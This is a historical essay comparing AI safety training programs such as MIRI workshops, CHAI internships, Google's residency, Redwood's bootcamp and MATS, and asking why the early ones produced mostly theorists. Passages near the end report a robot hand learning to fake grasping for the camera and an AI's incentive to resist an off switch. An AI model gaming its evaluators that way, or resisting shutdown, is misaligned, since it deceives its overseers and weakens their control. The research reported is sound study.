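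Three of the experimentalists eventually returned to theory. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory behind explaining how neural networks work, and Hilton became its executive director. Stiennon turned to game theory and theoretical computer science in 2021 with a grant from the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk. He then did research on agent foundations at Berkeley with Andrew Critch, who had also attended the November 2016 MIRI workshop.

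Stiennon's July 2018 post proposed an environment for studying counterfactuals. He began training language models at OpenAI the same year.

### Attending a program and being trained by it

A program can select people who can already do the work, introduce them to a problem or to one another, or teach them a new skill. Any of these could produce a list of participants with impressive careers. Showing that a program trained someone requires identifying a skill that the person lacked before, had afterward, and was taught or practiced in the program.

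By this standard, nobody in the table of experimentalists clearly learned to run experiments from MIRI. Perez and Hendrycks spent two days at a workshop and then years on their doctorates. MIRI more plausibly trained Nate Soares as a theorist, though he learned mostly by reading from its course list on his own.

Victoria Krakovna, who attended MIRI workshops in 2015 and 2016, trained as a researcher at Harvard, but the rationality community influenced what she worked on. Contact with the community during her doctorate made AI safety seem important to her. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she explains that organizing the institute's events also moved her thesis toward machine learning. She later joined DeepMind.

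Successful participants are also much easier to trace than unsuccessful ones. Companies, fellowships and conferences publish biographies of researchers they want to promote, while someone who tried alignment for a weekend and then chose another career has little reason to mention it. The 11 experimentalists are therefore probably far from typical of the 71.

Larger counts of alumni from later programs have similar problems. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzed more than 600 fellowship alumni and found that 80% were working in AI safety. It warned that the figures were compiled very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and a subjective judgment about each person's work. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a 2025 survey with 123 replies, mostly from engaged or successful alumni, who judged for themselves how much the program had helped.

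A comparison group would have been more useful than a longer list of alumni for judging whether the training had an effect. One possible group was the 37 promising applicants who did not attend a MIRI workshop in 2013. If they had gone into alignment at the same rate as the 23 who attended, selection would be a better explanation than training. The comparison would still be rough, because people who could spare a week in Berkeley may have been more interested from the start, and some of the 37 may have attended a later workshop. MIRI published no follow-up of either group.

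## Non-degree programs that did train experimenters

The experimentalists who had attended MIRI's events mostly learned to run experiments during a doctorate or at an AI company. Other people learned in programs that gave no degree. Google, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley ran such programs while MIRI and CFAR were running theirs. In 2018 MIRI also began to give grants for retraining in machine learning. Redwood Research's bootcamp and the MATS fellowship came later.

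### A year at Google

Google launched its Brain Residency in October 2015. The first residents arrived the following June to spend 12 months with the company's deep learning researchers. According to *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017), some residents had just finished a bachelor's degree, some had doctorates in other fields, such as neuroscience, and others had worked in industry for years.

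Residents started with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes in deep learning. Each then had a week to finish a short project, while staff matched residents with mentors and longer projects. Residents could choose a project from a list or propose their own, and could have more than one mentor at a time. Google compared the program to a year of a master's or PhD in deep learning.

In one early project, the residents Samuel Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer worked with two colleagues on a theory that predicts which neural networks can learn at all. The boundary between trainable and untrainable networks could be derived mathematically, but checking it required experiments. They trained many networks, mapped how accurate each became, and drew the predicted boundary on the same map. They repeated this with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units during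 training, at rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. If the theory holds, a calculation can replace a compute-intensive search through possible settings.

Metz and Liu (2017) reported in *The Google Brain Residency Program* that residents had published more than 30 papers by the end of the first year, including 15 at ICLR and 11 at ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The first class had 27 members (Meckley, 2019, *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*), so this was an average of more than one paper each. But residents usually wrote with experienced Google researchers, and the count doesn't show how much of the work was theirs.

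Many residents stayed at Google, and others went on to doctoral programs. Melody Guan, whose background was in statistics, physics and chemistry, had never done any "serious programming" before the residency. Guan had planned to do a doctorate in statistics but enrolled in computer science at Stanford after the residency instead.

### Six months at OpenAI

OpenAI's fellowship was shorter and much smaller. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) described it as an apprenticeship for people with no formal background in AI research. Fellows spent two months on a curriculum, learned about OpenAI's projects, and wrote a research proposal. They then had four months to carry it out with an OpenAI researcher as mentor. OpenAI paid them about as much as selective software internships in the San Francisco Bay Area did.

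Hall (2018) reports in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that all six fellows in the first class wrote or contributed to papers. One of them, Yilun Du, worked on energy-based models, which give each possible image a number that is low if the image looks realistic. These models are hard to train, and Du found ways to keep the training stable. Du then compared the resulting images with those from rival methods and tested how the models handled unfamiliar data. OpenAI hired all six fellows in the second class (OpenAI, 2019).

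Hall wrote that fellows had gone from "machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor" in six months. The 2018 call, however, asked applicants for past projects or evidence of substantial self-study, and a later call asked for research experience. OpenAI also gave priority to people who could join its staff afterward, so its hiring of fellows partly reflects how it selected them.

OpenAI Scholars, a related program for people from underrepresented groups, lasted three months. OpenAI presented the first eight participants as evidence that experienced software developers could learn machine learning quickly.

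In the late 2010s, Google's residency and OpenAI's fellowship trained machine learning researchers outside degree programs, but they had the staff and computers of leading AI labs. Neither program was mainly about alignment.

### Two internships in Berkeley

CHAI's internships are closer to MIRI's programs, because the two organizations worked on the same broad problem in the same city. They recruited interns together for one early summer program. Applicants sent a one- or two-page research proposal aimed at a particular adviser's interests. The advisers offered guidance but warned that they would not teach the material, and they expected most successful applicants to be doctoral students or exceptional undergraduates.

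CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) lists nine interns. Each had a research project and a PhD student who mentored them from the start of the project to publication. They also practiced deep reinforcement learning. Beth Barnes went on to DeepMind and Chris Cundy to a PhD at Stanford. Alex Turner was already a doctoral student and later led the side-effect experiments in larger gridworlds.

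MIRI also had six interns for ten weeks in the summer of 2018. MIRI (2018) reported that they concentrated on "tiling agents", agents that can trust the successors they build, and that some worked on decision theory. Both organizations took in talented people for a few months, and the interns mostly did the kind of research their hosts did. Applicants may also have chosen the host whose work they already liked.

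CHAI's later interns did similar work. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists eight, all remote. Eric Michaud, a Berkeley undergraduate, studied how to interpret reward models, which are networks trained to score behavior. Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate mentored by Daniel Filan, looked for clusters and modules. At MIRI's 2018 summer program, Filan had written a post about making neural networks readable, but it contained no experiments.

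The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford offered similar internships. According to FHI, past interns had built a software library for working out an agent's goals from its behavior and had worked on reinforcement learning with a human teacher.

### MIRI's retraining grants

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety. The money paid for stipends and guidance so that they could leave their jobs and study full-time for three to six months. Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, chose the recipients without a formal application process. MIRI had made only two grants by September.

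Shlegeris eventually gave a third grant, also to someone he had met through recruiting. The first two people to finish both replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning. Replicating a paper means writing a program from its description and checking whether the program achieves the published scores. When it doesn't, the programmer has to find out why, which is much of an experimentalist's daily work. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to return to the field.

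Two people are too few to judge the program by, and Shlegeris was looking for candidates who were already mostly sure they wanted to work on safety. Still, MIRI was able to help train people in experimental work when it paid for months of full-time practice.

The Long-Term Future Fund made a smaller grant of the same kind. Its *April 2019* (2019) grants included $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to write well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch and work through textbooks before applying for a PhD. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, was less confident about it than about any other he recommended in that round.

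### Three weeks at Redwood Research

By 2022 Shlegeris was at Redwood Research and had changed his mind about how people should start. He and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed a bootcamp in which participants wrote many small programs instead of trying to replicate whole papers. Shlegeris thought they would learn faster because they would find out sooner whether each program worked.

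The first bootcamp began in Berkeley on 3 January 2022. Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* promised three weeks of teaching by engineers from alignment organizations, with all expenses covered. Redwood had expected about 20 people, but 28 took part. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* sets out what they did:

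- Before arriving, they practiced with PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks.
- In week 1 they built an image classifier layer by layer, wrote their own training algorithms, and made a simple copy of parts of PyTorch.
- In week 2 they built the language models BERT and GPT-2, loaded the published parameters into them, and trained them further on new text.
- In week 3 they learned to split training across several processors, and applied reinforcement learning to language models.
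- Those who stayed for an optional fourth week did a project of their own.

Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and reading. Over three weeks, this came to at least 120 hours of programming, more than some university courses require in a term.

The copy of PyTorch had to perform backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter affects a network's loss. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by w to get h, then multiplies h by v to get its prediction p. If x = 2, w = 1 and v = 2, then h is 2 and the prediction is 4. If the right answer is 6, the loss (p − 6)² is also 4. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backward:

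slope of the loss with respect to p: 2(p − 6) = −4

with respect to v: −4 × h = −8

with respect to w: −4 × v × x = −16

Both parameters have negative slopes, so increasing either one reduces the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each slope. If the multiple is 0.01, v becomes 2.08 and w becomes 1.16, the prediction rises to about 4.83, and the loss falls to about 1.38. A participant whose code produces different numbers knows immediately that the code has a bug. Someone replicating a whole paper might wait hours for a bad score and then have dozens of possible causes to check.

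The curriculum contained very little about alignment, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris explained that alignment research on machine learning systems mostly requires the same skills as understanding those systems in general. He expected people to apply those skills to alignment later.

Redwood offered jobs to four of the bootcamp's 28 participants, and three accepted. This is a high proportion, since about two-thirds of the group were students who couldn't start work right away. Redwood also hired three of the teaching assistants. But the bootcamp had many more applicants than places and admitted only strong programmers who had done about a year of university-level applied mathematics, so participants needed little teaching beyond machine learning.

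Redwood Research ran its second and final bootcamp in August 2022. ARENA, a later bootcamp, built on Redwood's curriculum and on Jacob Hilton's published curriculum.

### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS began in late 2021 and gives its fellows a mentor and a research project rather than a course. It advises people who want a structured curriculum to look elsewhere. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers, with over 100 mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organizations.

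According to MATS, fellows in its 12-week summer 2026 program settle on a project with their mentor in the first weeks. They write a research plan, revise it as results come in, and present a poster at a final symposium. They also have a research manager who checks in regularly, comments on plans, and helps when a project gets stuck.

How often fellows see their mentors varies. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows in the group supervised by Anthropic researchers meet their mentors weekly, and some teams also hold short daily meetings on their own. Each project has one primary mentor who makes the main decisions. Teams at the first AI Safety Camp had much less supervision.

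MATS fellows in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and mentoring, so the typical fellow does more research in the extension than in the program.

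MATS also accepts theorists and policy researchers, but much of its work is experimental. Its winter 2026 symposium, for example, featured a project on uncovering misaligned language models by retraining a limited number of their parameters.

Its admissions process favors people who can already do such work. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026), and roughly 120 received offers. Language models graded applicants to the experimental track with this formula, as *Where do MATS alumni go?* explains:

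score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution makes up 35% of an applicant's total score. It is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so engineering counts for 28% of the total and mathematics for 7%. The research score also falls by 15% if an applicant's experience is only in a neighboring area, and by 40% if it is only in a distant one. Under this scoring, a logician with no code to show would have a much worse chance than at a MIRI workshop in 2013.

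### What MATS alumni report

In January 2026 MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded an organization or research team. It gave no response rate for these figures.

The 2025 alumni survey also has no published response rate, but based on the number of people who had been through MATS by then, its 123 replies probably came from between a quarter and a third of alumni. Detailed results cover 106 of the 123. About 64% of these had published something since the program, and about a third had a paper at a top conference. The employment results are less reliable because the analysis's table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, while its written summary gives "50–80%+".

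Survey respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three help in a job search but don't make anyone better at experiments.

MATS did report a response rate for an earlier survey, in 2024, when 72 alumni of its first four programs (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work and about 90% if all of them were.

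### The price of a place

In May 2018, Open Philanthropy committed about $1,245,000 over five years to its first class of PhD fellows, seven machine learning students, according to the funder's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The table compares the amount per person with what three shorter programs paid or offered.

| Program | Length | Amount per person | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowship, 2018 | 5 years | About $178,000 | About $3,000 |
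| MIRI research interns, 2018 | About 2.5 months | About $19,000 | About $7,600 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $27,000, plus housing, meals and travel | About $9,800 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical projects | 12 weeks | Up to about $60,000, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $22,400 |

The short programs cost less per person but much more per month. Most of the increase at MATS comes from computing. A technical fellow there in 2027 could spend more on computing in 12 weeks than a PhD fellow received in a year.

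The amounts leave out some costs, such as what universities spend on professors and equipment and what MATS spends on staff. The PhD money also went to people who already had some training. Open Philanthropy chose the seven from more than 180 applicants, and one of the seven, Noam Brown, had already created the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. The first AI Safety Camp, whose organizers were unpaid, cost far less than any of these programs.

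### What the earlier programs lacked

In all of these programs, participants could spend weeks or months writing code, running it, and finding out why it had failed. MIRI's workshops and CFAR's courses for computer scientists were too short for this, and the summer fellows had only a few days for research. The longer programs usually also provided a mentor who was a professional experimenter. Google and MATS supplied large amounts of computing, although, judging by the retraining grants, a beginner could start with much less.

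The programs also chose people who needed less training. OpenAI wanted past projects, Redwood wanted strong programmers, and MATS gives some applicants coding tests. Guan's experience at Google shows that there were exceptions. However, many people at MIRI's and CFAR's events were professional programmers too, so coding ability alone does not explain the difference in admissions.

Participants in the later programs also had more to experiment on. Google released BERT in 2018 and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so nobody at MIRI's 2013 workshops could have done the second week of Redwood's bootcamp. But Google's first residents were already training networks in the summer of 2016, when MIRI held the first of its machine learning workshops.

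## Why the programs mostly produced theorists

As far as anyone can trace them, people who attended the early programs later went into theory and experimental work in about equal numbers. But almost everything they produced at the programs was definitions, proofs and arguments, while newcomers at Google and OpenAI were training models during some of the same years.

| Program | Organizer's agenda | Entrants | Length | Mentors | Computing | Main output |
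|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI logic workshops, 2012–2018 | Logic, decision theory | Mostly mathematicians and computer scientists | 2 days to 3 weeks | MIRI's theorists | Hardly any needed | Theorems, hires |
| MIRIx, from 2014 | Mostly MIRI's problems | Students, academics, amateurs | Occasional meetings | Rarely any | None provided | A few theory papers |
| MIRI machine learning workshops, 2016–2017 | Safety of future learning systems | Veterans, students, engineers | 2–3 days | MIRI's theorists | None recorded | Discussion |
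| Summer fellows, 2015–2019 | Reasoning, MIRI's research | Undergraduates to assistant professors | 2–3 weeks | MIRI and CFAR staff | None recorded | Essays, an influential theory paper, hires |
| AIRCS, 2018–2020 | Reasoning, AI risk, recruiting | Mostly programmers | 4–5 days | MIRI and CFAR staff | None recorded | Career changes |
| AI Safety Camp, 2018 | Chosen by participants | Junior researchers, newcomers | 6 weeks part-time, then 10 days | Occasional advice | None recorded | Gridworld software, a theory paper |
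| MIRI retraining grants, 2018 | Machine learning skills | Programmers | 3–6 months | Some guidance | Not recorded | Replications of published experiments |
| CHAI internships, 2017–2018 | Alignment, often through machine learning | Undergraduates, doctoral students | A few months | A PhD student each | Not recorded | Research projects |
| OpenAI Fellows, 2018 | Machine learning | Self-taught newcomers | 6 months | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's | Papers, hires |
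| Google Brain Residency, from 2016 | Deep learning | New graduates to PhDs in other fields | 12 months | Google researchers | Google's | Over 30 papers in the first year |

The theoretical programs differ from the experimental ones in nearly every column, so at least six explanations are plausible. The organizers may have taught the problems they thought mattered, or recruited people who were already theorists. A few days at a whiteboard may suit proofs better than experiments. There may have been too few people to supervise experiments, or too few safety experiments to imitate. People who liked machine learning may also have gone elsewhere.

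### MIRI's case for theory first

MIRI chose theory deliberately. MIRI (2015) explained that it found problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". It then kept the problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI.

Its main example was a computer the size of Jupiter, meant to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Researchers already knew, in principle, how to make such a computer maximize a score that it receives from outside and cannot tamper with. It treats every possible program, up to some size, as a guess about where the score comes from. It discards guesses that conflict with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that the remaining guesses predict will score highest, all without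 having to examine how any guess works internally.

The computer isn't given a score for diamond, so it would have to look inside its own model of the world and find the carbon atoms. It would have to keep finding them even after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write this program, even for a computer with unlimited computing power, and MIRI concluded that some basic concepts were probably missing.

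MIRI called testing "essential, but not sufficient". It cited a 2002 study in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors that a human designer would rely on. A simulation that included only the features the designers thought relevant would never have revealed this possibility. MIRI expected a smarter-than-human system to find far more surprising solutions, and therefore wanted designers to understand why a system would work before they ran it in the real world.

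Soares and Fallenstein divided that understanding into two parts: knowing exactly what problem a system should solve, and knowing why a particular system can be expected to solve it. The second part would have to wait for practical smarter-than-human systems, but theorists could start on the first right away. They thought most of the work of aligning real systems would be "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs.

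MIRI came close to the view that experiments on the systems of the day would reveal little about much more capable ones, but it did not quite state it, and it had no objection to other people's experiments. In 2016 a reviewer for Open Philanthropy gave an example of good machine learning research. The research addressed a common learning algorithm that tends to overestimate how well it will do, because it picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. If two actions are both worth 5 points and the estimates contain random errors, the higher estimate will usually be above 5. Researchers had found a correction and shown that it improved performance. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that such research was a good use of effort. He expected the machine learning community to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI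 could contribute more elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described progress as mainly a matter of conceptual clarity, and gave the example of an off switch. Stuart Armstrong had proposed compensating an AI for being switched off, so that it would have no reason to resist. If the AI expects 10 points for carrying on and 2 for stopping, the designer adds 8 points for stopping. Yudkowsky wrote that the proposal completely failed, but had still moved people from joking about the danger to working on a definite problem. One difficulty is that an AI with nothing to lose from a broken switch has no reason to keep the switch working. A student can find a flaw like this by thinking, without building anything.

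MIRI's evidence that this approach could succeed was mostly historical. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were modern computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. When someone asked in June 2015 how MIRI could do relevant work without concrete feedback, Soares imagined putting the same question to Kolmogorov, who would have had to work out what "chance" meant before he could answer. But these examples are famous successes, and MIRI did not count the attempts at foundations that failed. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practice had often come before theory, but argued that theory should come first when mistakes could kill people.

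### Objections and replies

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 and reported that its technical advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making AI safer. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $3 million over two years but gave it $500,000.

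The four advisers who reviewed the papers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the main alternative to MIRI's agenda, so they were well informed but not neutral. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

One reviewer doubted that Löb's theorem would cause problems for a real AI, because real systems would rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it was useful. Soares agreed that advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he replied that a rule of thumb approximates something, and if that thing does not work, the rule of thumb probably won't either. MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7".

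Another reviewer complained that MIRI's results described what a reasoner would do eventually, given unlimited time. One of MIRI's criteria would even allow a system to be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation. The reviewer wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now. Soares answered that the models were meant to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not to serve as designs for real systems.

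He thought most of the disagreement came down to two questions: how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change what kind of powerful AI people built first. Events have gone against MIRI on the second question. The most capable systems of 2026 come from deep learning, the case in which the advisers thought MIRI's work was least likely to help. The first question is still open, and current systems are hard to understand in just the way that worried MIRI.

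Open Philanthropy called its own judgment of the work's relevance tentative, and its next evaluation of MIRI's research was more favorable.

### Judgments from MIRI and others since 2024

In *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update*, MIRI concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its current account of its history, it writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". Technical research was its main focus until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). It now mostly warns the public and policymakers about the race to build superintelligence, and describes alignment research as "a fairly small part of our activities".

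MIRI thinks the whole field was too slow, including the researchers who ran experiments, so none of this shows that MIRI should have run experiments instead. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time", because it did good research and many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The same employee said that MIRI's big research push of 2020–2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

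A critic in that discussion objected that MIRI had reached the same conclusions about deep learning as about older, hand-coded kinds of AI, although the two work very differently. A MIRI employee replied that the kind of AI had never been central to the argument. On this view, any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe, and deep learning makes the problem worse because nobody designs the details. This view also helps to explain MIRI's teaching, since a student does not need to know any one kind of AI in detail if the problem is much the same for all of them.

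People outside MIRI disagree about what the theory achieved. In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to the work on programs that cooperate by proof called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AIs now in development. Another reader suspected that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics. The retrospective's author replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. The author also defended MIRI's plan as one that "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agents rather than to spend money and computing on systems that nobody understood.

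### How much the agenda explains

MIRI's agenda visibly influenced the work done at its programs. Nearly half of the fellows' posts from the summer program's two writing days were about decision theory or logic. The Los Angeles MIRIx group left out practical questions, following MIRI's guidelines. Around 2018, MIRI's interns worked mostly on theory, while CHAI's practiced deep reinforcement learning. At the AI Safety Camp, whose organizers had no research agenda of their own, one team built gridworld software and another proved theorems.

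The machine learning workshops of 2016–2017 covered a new subject but led to no recorded experiments. Jessica Taylor, who led the program, preferred theory, so MIRI's method stayed the same. Adding machine learning to the agenda was not enough to produce experiments, but it is unclear what would have happened if MIRI had asked for them.

### The people who came

Recruitment may explain the results, since many participants were already theorists when they arrived. MIRI wrote in 2015 that it selected its own researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, and most of the participants with PhDs at its 2013 workshops were mathematicians. Some came for the mathematics itself. In the discussion of the retrospective, a former research associate recalls joining MIRI's predecessor "in the hope of doing decision theory math" and being disappointed that there wasn't more of it.

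But mathematicians could become experimentalists. Jacob Hilton and Nisan Stiennon, two mathematicians who attended MIRI's workshops, later did experimental work at OpenAI. They may not be typical, since they chose to join a company where people did such work. Still, recruiting mathematicians cannot by itself explain why the two produced no experiments at the workshops.

It is harder to tell whether reading the same websites mattered. Some participants, such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, had met through LessWrong. Many applicants who attended the 2013 workshops were new to MIRI, but they could easily have read LessWrong for years without writing to the organization. Nobody appears to have systematically asked participants what they had read.

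### Days, months and computers

Program length could explain most of the cases in the table. Programs that lasted days or a few weeks mainly produced theory, and most that lasted months produced experiments. The most useful comparison is between two MIRI programs, the AIRCS workshops and the retraining grants. Buck Shlegeris chose people for both, and programmers were the main audience for both, but only the grants gave them months to practice and led to replicated experiments. MIRI could therefore support experimental training when it paid people to practice, although the known results come from only two people.

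Two cases do not fit the idea that short programs favored theory. MIRI's interns had ten weeks in the summer of 2018 and still worked on theory. The camp's gridworld team had only ten days together but wrote software for an experimental problem.

Theory papers also took years to finish. The paper on programs that cooperate by proof took about two years, and the camp's theory paper took three and a half. But participants can start a proof at a short workshop and continue it by email with pencil and paper. A team that spends most of its ten days getting a program to run may go home with nothing to continue. Short events therefore favor theory even when theory papers take as long to finish as experimental ones.

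Money also limited what MIRI could offer, and it could afford workshops long before it could have afforded a residency. Its expenses in 2015 were $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2018, its interns cost about $7,600 a month each. At that rate, a year-long residency for 27 people, the size of Google's first class, would have cost about $2.5 million even without a large computing budget.

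### Who could have supervised experiments

A beginner whose model fails to learn needs someone who can tell whether the code has a bug or the idea is wrong. MIRI had only three researchers in July 2015, all of them theorists. So few people outside MIRI knew both machine learning and alignment that the same four names appear on *Concrete Problems* and on Open Philanthropy's review. At Google, OpenAI and CHAI, by contrast, every newcomer had a mentor who worked on machine learning.

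Supervision was scarce in theory too, and Open Philanthropy's reviews show what a supervisor might have caught. One reviewed paper was about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after very long delays. An outside reviewer found several gaps in its main proof, though they looked repairable, and thought an existing framework would have been enough. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and that the notation was more unusual than necessary, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". Taylor then published the missing steps.

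A lack of supervisors therefore made the theory worse without stopping it. It may have hindered experiments more, but the camp's gridworld team and the people with retraining grants still managed with limited guidance. Both groups started from published work, so they knew what a correct result should look like.

### The 2017 work on human preferences

Before 2017, little work of this kind had been published. *Concrete Problems* had proposed safety experiments in 2016, but it gave students no code to run or results to improve on. In June 2017, Christiano, Jan Leike and four other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method that became the best-known early example. They wanted to teach a program a task that people can recognize but cannot easily define.

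1. The program acts in a video game or a simulated body, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one closer to the desired behavior.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a reward so that the preferred clips have higher totals. It uses the formula that InstructGPT's developers later applied to written answers.
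4. The program learns to earn more of this reward, people compare new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a good backflip. The training used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They also tested the method with parts left out. In the game of Pong, when people judged clips only at the beginning of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. In another trial, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Researchers could now watch, measure and try to fix the problem Taylor had been concerned about, in which a system fools the camera instead of making a sandwich.

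This made the paper a turning point for experimental work on alignment. Theorists had discussed for years how to specify what people want, and the paper tested a partial solution on existing systems. Other researchers could change the task, the kind of feedback or the learning algorithm and compare their results with the published ones. DeepMind's gridworlds followed in November 2017 and needed much less computing power.

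The timing fits only some of the programs. MIRI's last machine learning workshop was two months before the paper came out, and the camp's gridworld team started from environments that were only a few months old. But the summer fellows of 2018 and 2019 could have read both papers, and they still wrote few posts about machine learning. Published examples made safety experiments easier for people who wanted to do them, but didn't change what a program with a theoretical agenda taught.

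### Those who went elsewhere

Someone who wanted to train models in 2016 had better options than a weekend workshop at MIRI. A doctorate offered several years of supervision, and Google's residency offered one year of supervision with far more computing power. If such people mostly stayed away, the early programs would have looked theoretical regardless of what they taught.

The evidence for why the programs mostly produced theorists is only indirect. Open Philanthropy thought that funding MIRI would generally not draw researchers away from places such as the top AI labs, which suggests that MIRI and those labs drew on mostly different people. In 2018 the summer program overlapped with three AI conferences, so some people had to choose between them. Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks, who attended the April 2017 workshop as guests, went on to doctorates in machine learning instead of further MIRI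 programs.

Perez and Hendrycks are also evidence that MIRI could attract people interested in machine learning when it invited them, but a two-day program could not give them a reason to stay. No survey of machine learning students from that time is on record, so it is unknown how many others never applied.

### Causes that come together

Switching the workshops' subject to machine learning was not enough to produce experimentalists. The machine learning workshops kept the same format and many of the same people, and there is no record of participants producing experiments. A mathematical background was not a lasting obstacle, since some mathematicians became experimentalists after moving to AI companies, where they gained time, colleagues and computers.

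Other causes are much harder to separate. Google and OpenAI provided time, mentors and computing together, so their results cannot show which mattered most. The retraining grants suggest that time to practice can help a lot even without a large laboratory. From 2017 on, examples of safety experiments became available just as companies were hiring more people to do such work, so the effect of having examples to copy is hard to distinguish from the effect of better jobs.

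MIRI's research agenda partly determined whom it recruited and how long its events lasted. MIRI wanted theorems, so it invited people who could prove them, and they needed only a room and a few days. A shortage of money would have kept the events short in any case. The agenda is therefore the best single explanation for the work done at MIRI's own programs. It explains less about the AI Safety Camp, where participants chose their own topics and had very little time.

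The summer when CHAI and MIRI recruited interns together could have provided a better test. If they had randomly assigned suitable applicants to the two organizations, any later difference in the interns' work would have been due to the host and not to the kind of applicant who chose it. Instead, applicants sought the advisers they wanted.
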